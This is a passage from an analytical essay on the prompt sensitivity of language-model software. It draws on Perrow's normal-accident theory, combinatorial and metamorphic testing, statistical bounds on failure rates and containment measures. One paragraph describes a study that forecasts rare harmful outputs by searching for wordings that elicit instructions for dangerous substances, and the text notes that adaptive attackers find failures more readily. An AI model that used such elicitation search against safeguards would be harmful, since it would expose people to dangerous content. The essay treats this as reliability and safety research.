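The closest match in deployed software is Claude Code, where a length limit combined with other prompt changes led to worse code, while two unrelated faults made the problem harder to diagnose. This is a single case, and the result was not a disaster. Language-model software therefore seems to have the property Perrow described, but the experiments on prompt sensitivity mostly show the simpler problem of a single component responding erratically to its input.

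Perrow also thought that complexity was dangerous mainly in combination with tight coupling, where a process has no slack and one event leads directly to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can teach an absent lecturer's class. A program that suggests a department to a clerk is also loosely coupled, because the clerk can correct it. An agent that deletes files without waiting for approval is tightly coupled. Developers can often choose between these designs even when they can't make the model more predictable.

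Critics have questioned whether accidents in such systems are inevitable. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on aviation safety, argues that complexity and coupling make an accident possible, but that an event must still set it off. With prompt sensitivity, that event might be an unusual message or a new model version. The theory doesn't predict how often such events occur, so their frequency has to be measured.

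### Perrow's theory in writing about AI

Several authors have applied Perrow's theory to AI, but to whole systems or organizations rather than to prompt wording. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on research into organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents. It concludes that people and AI systems in high-risk settings must together work like such an organization.

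Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), writing about the companies that build the models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that repeated success leads organizations to accept warning signs as normal. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators had a habit of handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them. A team that fixes each odd answer by adding a line to the prompt, without recording why, could develop the same habit. This is an analogy, and the paper has no data on how teams manage their prompts.

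### Six tests for 1,024 formats

The number of possible prompts is the most obvious obstacle to listing failure conditions. Ten formatting choices with two options each, such as colon or dash and capitals or lower case, produce 2^10 = 1,024 formats.

Software testers have a standard way of dealing with such numbers, called combinatorial testing. They choose a small set of tests, a covering array, in which every combination of values for any two choices occurs at least once. For ten two-way choices, six tests are enough. The letters A to J below stand for the ten choices, and 0 and 1 for the two options:

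| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choices A and J, for example, are 0 and 0 in test 1, 1 and 0 in test 2, 1 and 1 in test 4, and 0 and 1 in test 5. All 45 pairs take these four combinations, because every choice is 0 in test 1 and 1 in three of the last five tests. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so both choices in a pair are 1 in at least one test. No two choices are 1 in the same three tests, so each is also 1 in some test where the other is 0.

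Free and commercial programs generate such arrays for larger problems and can also apply rules about which values may occur together. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which such rules exclude two of 36 combinations. FormatSpread's ban on line breaks inside single-line formats is one such rule.

According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing assumes that most failures come from interactions between only a few factors. Three choices with two options each already have eight combinations, so six tests can't cover them all. Nobody has shown that this assumption about failures holds for prompts. *Brittlebench* combined at most two different changes at a time, so it can't show how much a third would add.

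The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the input, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the tester treats the whole image and the whole text as two factors, covering every pair means testing every image variant with every text variant. Splitting each factor into a type of change and a level of severity allows fewer tests, but the guarantee then covers only pairs of those features. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than by how much of the input space it covers.

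### Why ordinary software is easier to test

Ordinary programs also have more possible inputs than anyone could list. A field for ten lower-case letters accepts 26^10 different inputs, about 141 trillion, yet people rely on programs with such fields every day. On this view, the argument about language models is flawed because it would apply equally to these programs.

Programmers handle the large number of possible inputs by dividing them into groups that the code treats alike and testing a few from each. For example, if a line of code removes the spaces around a name, a programmer can read that line and confirm that the number of spaces doesn't matter. Nobody can read a language model's weights to find out which prompts it treats alike. Testing nearby formats doesn't reveal such groups either, judging by FormatSpread's chains.

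Developers can remove some kinds of prompt variation without listing every variant in advance. One line of code can strip the spaces around each message before it reaches the model, and similar code can standardize line breaks, quotation marks and the order of tools. Such code can't standardize paraphrases, because recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing is the kind of task the developer needed a model for in the first place.

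Ordinary software can also fail through unforeseen interactions, so its contrast with language models is one of degree. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* mentions software failures among the risks that people were only beginning to recognize at the time.

### How many cases reveal a changed error rate

Six tests are enough if the wrong combination makes a program crash, because one run reveals the fault. The effect of a prompt change is usually less visible, because the model still answers most questions correctly and makes only somewhat more mistakes.

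Suppose accuracy is 90% in one format and 87% in another. The number of questions n that a tester needs for each format is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With these figures,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.113) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

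Testing six formats then takes about 10,600 answers, and testing all 1,024 takes about 1.8 million. Testing them all would also produce false alarms. If all the formats were equally good, comparing the other 1,023 with the current one would show about 51 significant differences by chance.

The formula applies when each format is tested on different questions. Testing the formats on the same questions reduces the number needed. If 6% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough.

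A Plackett–Burman design, a classical scheme for experiments with many factors, saves even more. A tester can use 12 formats, with each option appearing in six of them. With 295 different questions per format, there are 1,770 answers with capitals and 1,770 without. The same 3,540 answers also serve to compare colons with dashes and the options for the other eight choices. The design assumes that the effect of each choice doesn't depend on the others. If two choices interact strongly, the result can look like an effect of a third.

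Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, developed designs for a related problem. A developer has p optional components for a prompt, such as a worked example or a request to check the answer, but wants to use only k of them at a time. In a balanced set of n prompts, each component appears r times and each pair appears together λ times:

r = nk / p

λ = nk(k − 1) / [p(p − 1)]

With ten components, three per prompt and 30 prompts, each component appears nine times and each pair appears together twice. Many other choices of these three numbers don't give whole-number counts, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that gets as close to balance as possible. They tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with school mathematics problems. Their components change what the prompt asks for, but a tester could plan combinations of typos, padding and separators in the same way.

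### Tests that need no answer key

Thousands of test questions are expensive if a person has to write the correct answer to each one. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether two answers fit together. A tester specifies a relation between two inputs and the relation that should then hold between their outputs. For a paraphrase, the rule is

if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁)

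where f(x) is the program's answer to x. A company whose program forwards customer messages could paraphrase last month's messages and count how many go to a different department. If only one department is right for each message, every such difference reveals at least one error, and nobody has to know which department was correct.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 of these relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models' outputs violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that a description left open whether a man was performing, but after a paraphrase it answered that he was. Tests with an answer key found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found 11% of failures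 that the answer-key tests had missed.

Many of the reported violations were false alarms, but it is unclear whether most were. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and give a figure of around 60%, which they label as both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. A typical false alarm would be a "paraphrase" that changes the meaning. The study tested three models that are now old. It kept the instructions the same and varied only the text the models had to process, so its results don't cover changes of template.

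The catalog shows that people can list many kinds of change, and that one list can serve several tasks and models. It also shows that the expected effect of a change depends heavily on the task, so a tester can't assume that capitals are always irrelevant. Under one relation, reversing the case of every letter should leave a text's sentiment unchanged, while under another, putting the nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger.

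Metamorphic testing can't find an error that both versions share, or a kind of change that nobody has added to the catalog. It is also still rare in this field. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these experiments, calls its use on language models "unexpectedly underexplored".

### Bounding the failure rate without listing the causes

Designers can estimate how often failures occur without knowing what causes them. They can take a random sample of real messages, check the answers and count the errors. The sample contains typos, odd spacing and strange phrasings about as often as users produce them, including kinds nobody would have thought to list.

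A clean result still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent cases is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 3,000 successes therefore don't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases:

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 10,000 messages a day |
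|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 100 days |

A company may accept ten errors a day from a program that sorts customer messages, and checking 3,000 cases is practical. It may need to check the number of cases in the last row if the program could give a patient dangerous advice.

Barkett and colleagues call it "a logically invalid inference" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is too strong for a random sample, since 3,000 successes are evidence against a failure rate of 1%. Their warning applies when people treat such a record as proof or rely on it after conditions have changed.

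An average can also hide a much higher error rate in one group. If 2% of users write in a dialect that causes errors in 5% of their messages, and no other users get errors, the overall rate is only 1 in 1,000. To find the problem, designers need a separate sample from that group, and they have to suspect a difference before they collect one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

For rare failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a method that needs far fewer queries than the software will eventually receive. Instead of recording only whether a query led to a bad output, they measure the probability p that it does so, even when this is tiny. Then they look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases:

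1. Measure p for each query in a small test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, or 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the scores lie on a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000, although no query in the test set had a probability near either figure.

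Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. A model wrote many different queries for each substance, so the experiment resembles a search for the wording most likely to get a harmful answer. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

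The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts missed by a wide margin. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer can therefore use the method to decide where to look for failures, but its forecast is not a safe upper limit.

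Very small probabilities are difficult to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating them by sampling the model's internal activations instead of its text, and suggests using the estimates as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues.

All these estimates assume that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that data from a trial release can reduce the mismatch but can't account for changes over time. They also assume that people don't adapt their queries to the model's responses. A bound for ordinary customers therefore doesn't apply to attackers, who can adapt their queries and find failures far more often than a random sample suggests, just as FormatSpread found its worst formats by searching for them.

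### What a fixed template leaves open

A developer who worries about 1,024 formats can choose one and keep it. Most of the experiments on separators, delimiters and example order then concern decisions the developer makes once, before release. Users are not affected by a format that would have scored 10 points lower if the program never uses it. Fixing the format takes almost no effort and answers a large part of the argument.

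The developer still has to check that the chosen format isn't one of the bad ones, and to repeat the check after every edit. Fixing the template also has no effect on text that comes from elsewhere:

| Source of variation | Can designers list the variants? | Can they bound the failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Yes, if they fix it | Yes, by testing it |
| Users' wording | Only by kind | Yes, while new messages resemble the sample |
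| Documents and tool results | Only by kind | Yes, until their authors change them |
| New model version | No | Only by testing again |

The model version is the hardest of these to deal with. When the provider withdraws a version, the developer can't predict from the old test results which prompts will do worse on the new one. The developer can rerun the tests on the new version before switching, which gives a new estimate of how often failures occur but not a list of the conditions that cause them.

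### Containing a wrong answer

Safety engineers often start from the damage they want to prevent instead of its causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on Perrow and recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for risks that arise from unforeseen interactions. Designers using this method list the losses they can't accept, then the actions that could lead to them, then the limits that would prevent those actions.

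The list of failure conditions can be short even when their causes are too many to list. A program that handles refunds can do harm by paying too much, paying the wrong person or refusing a valid claim. The company can cap automatic refunds at $50, allow payments only to the card used for the purchase, and let customers request human review of a refusal. These limits work the same way whether the error came from a typo, a new model version or an undiscovered cause.

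Checks on the output work less well, because an answer can have the right format and still be wrong. A $50 cap on refunds also allows smaller losses. If the program pays 1,000 refunds a day and wrongly pays the full $50 in 1% of cases, it loses $500 a day without exceeding the cap. The company can accept that loss or reduce it by checking a sample. Other tasks have no useful limit of this kind. If a model advises someone with a serious illness to stay at home, the harm comes from the content of the answer, and the software can't limit the damage once the patient has followed the advice.

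Added safeguards can also fail. *JudgeSense* found that when a judge model screens answers, its verdicts change with the wording of its own prompt. Perrow's article reports a similar argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that backup systems may do more harm than good in complex systems. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. But a fixed refund cap adds very little complexity, because a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it without reading the prompt.

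### Steadier models and rarer failures

The problem may shrink as models improve. GPT-4.1 was much less sensitive to formatting than small open models, and shuffling answer options hardly affected the accuracy of strong reasoning models. If this trend continues, failure conditions missing from a designer's list will cause fewer errors.

However, progress has been uneven. Typos still lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy, although some of the typos changed the numbers in the questions. A model can handle new separators well and still be sensitive to misspelled words, so improvement on one kind of change isn't evidence of improvement on others.

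Rarer failures are harder to detect. When a prompt change increases the error rate from 10% to 13%, a tester needs about 1,770 cases per format to detect the increase. If a better model's error rate rises by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.3%, the tester needs about 19,800. The better model makes far fewer errors, but a test of the same size is more likely to miss a prompt change that increases them.
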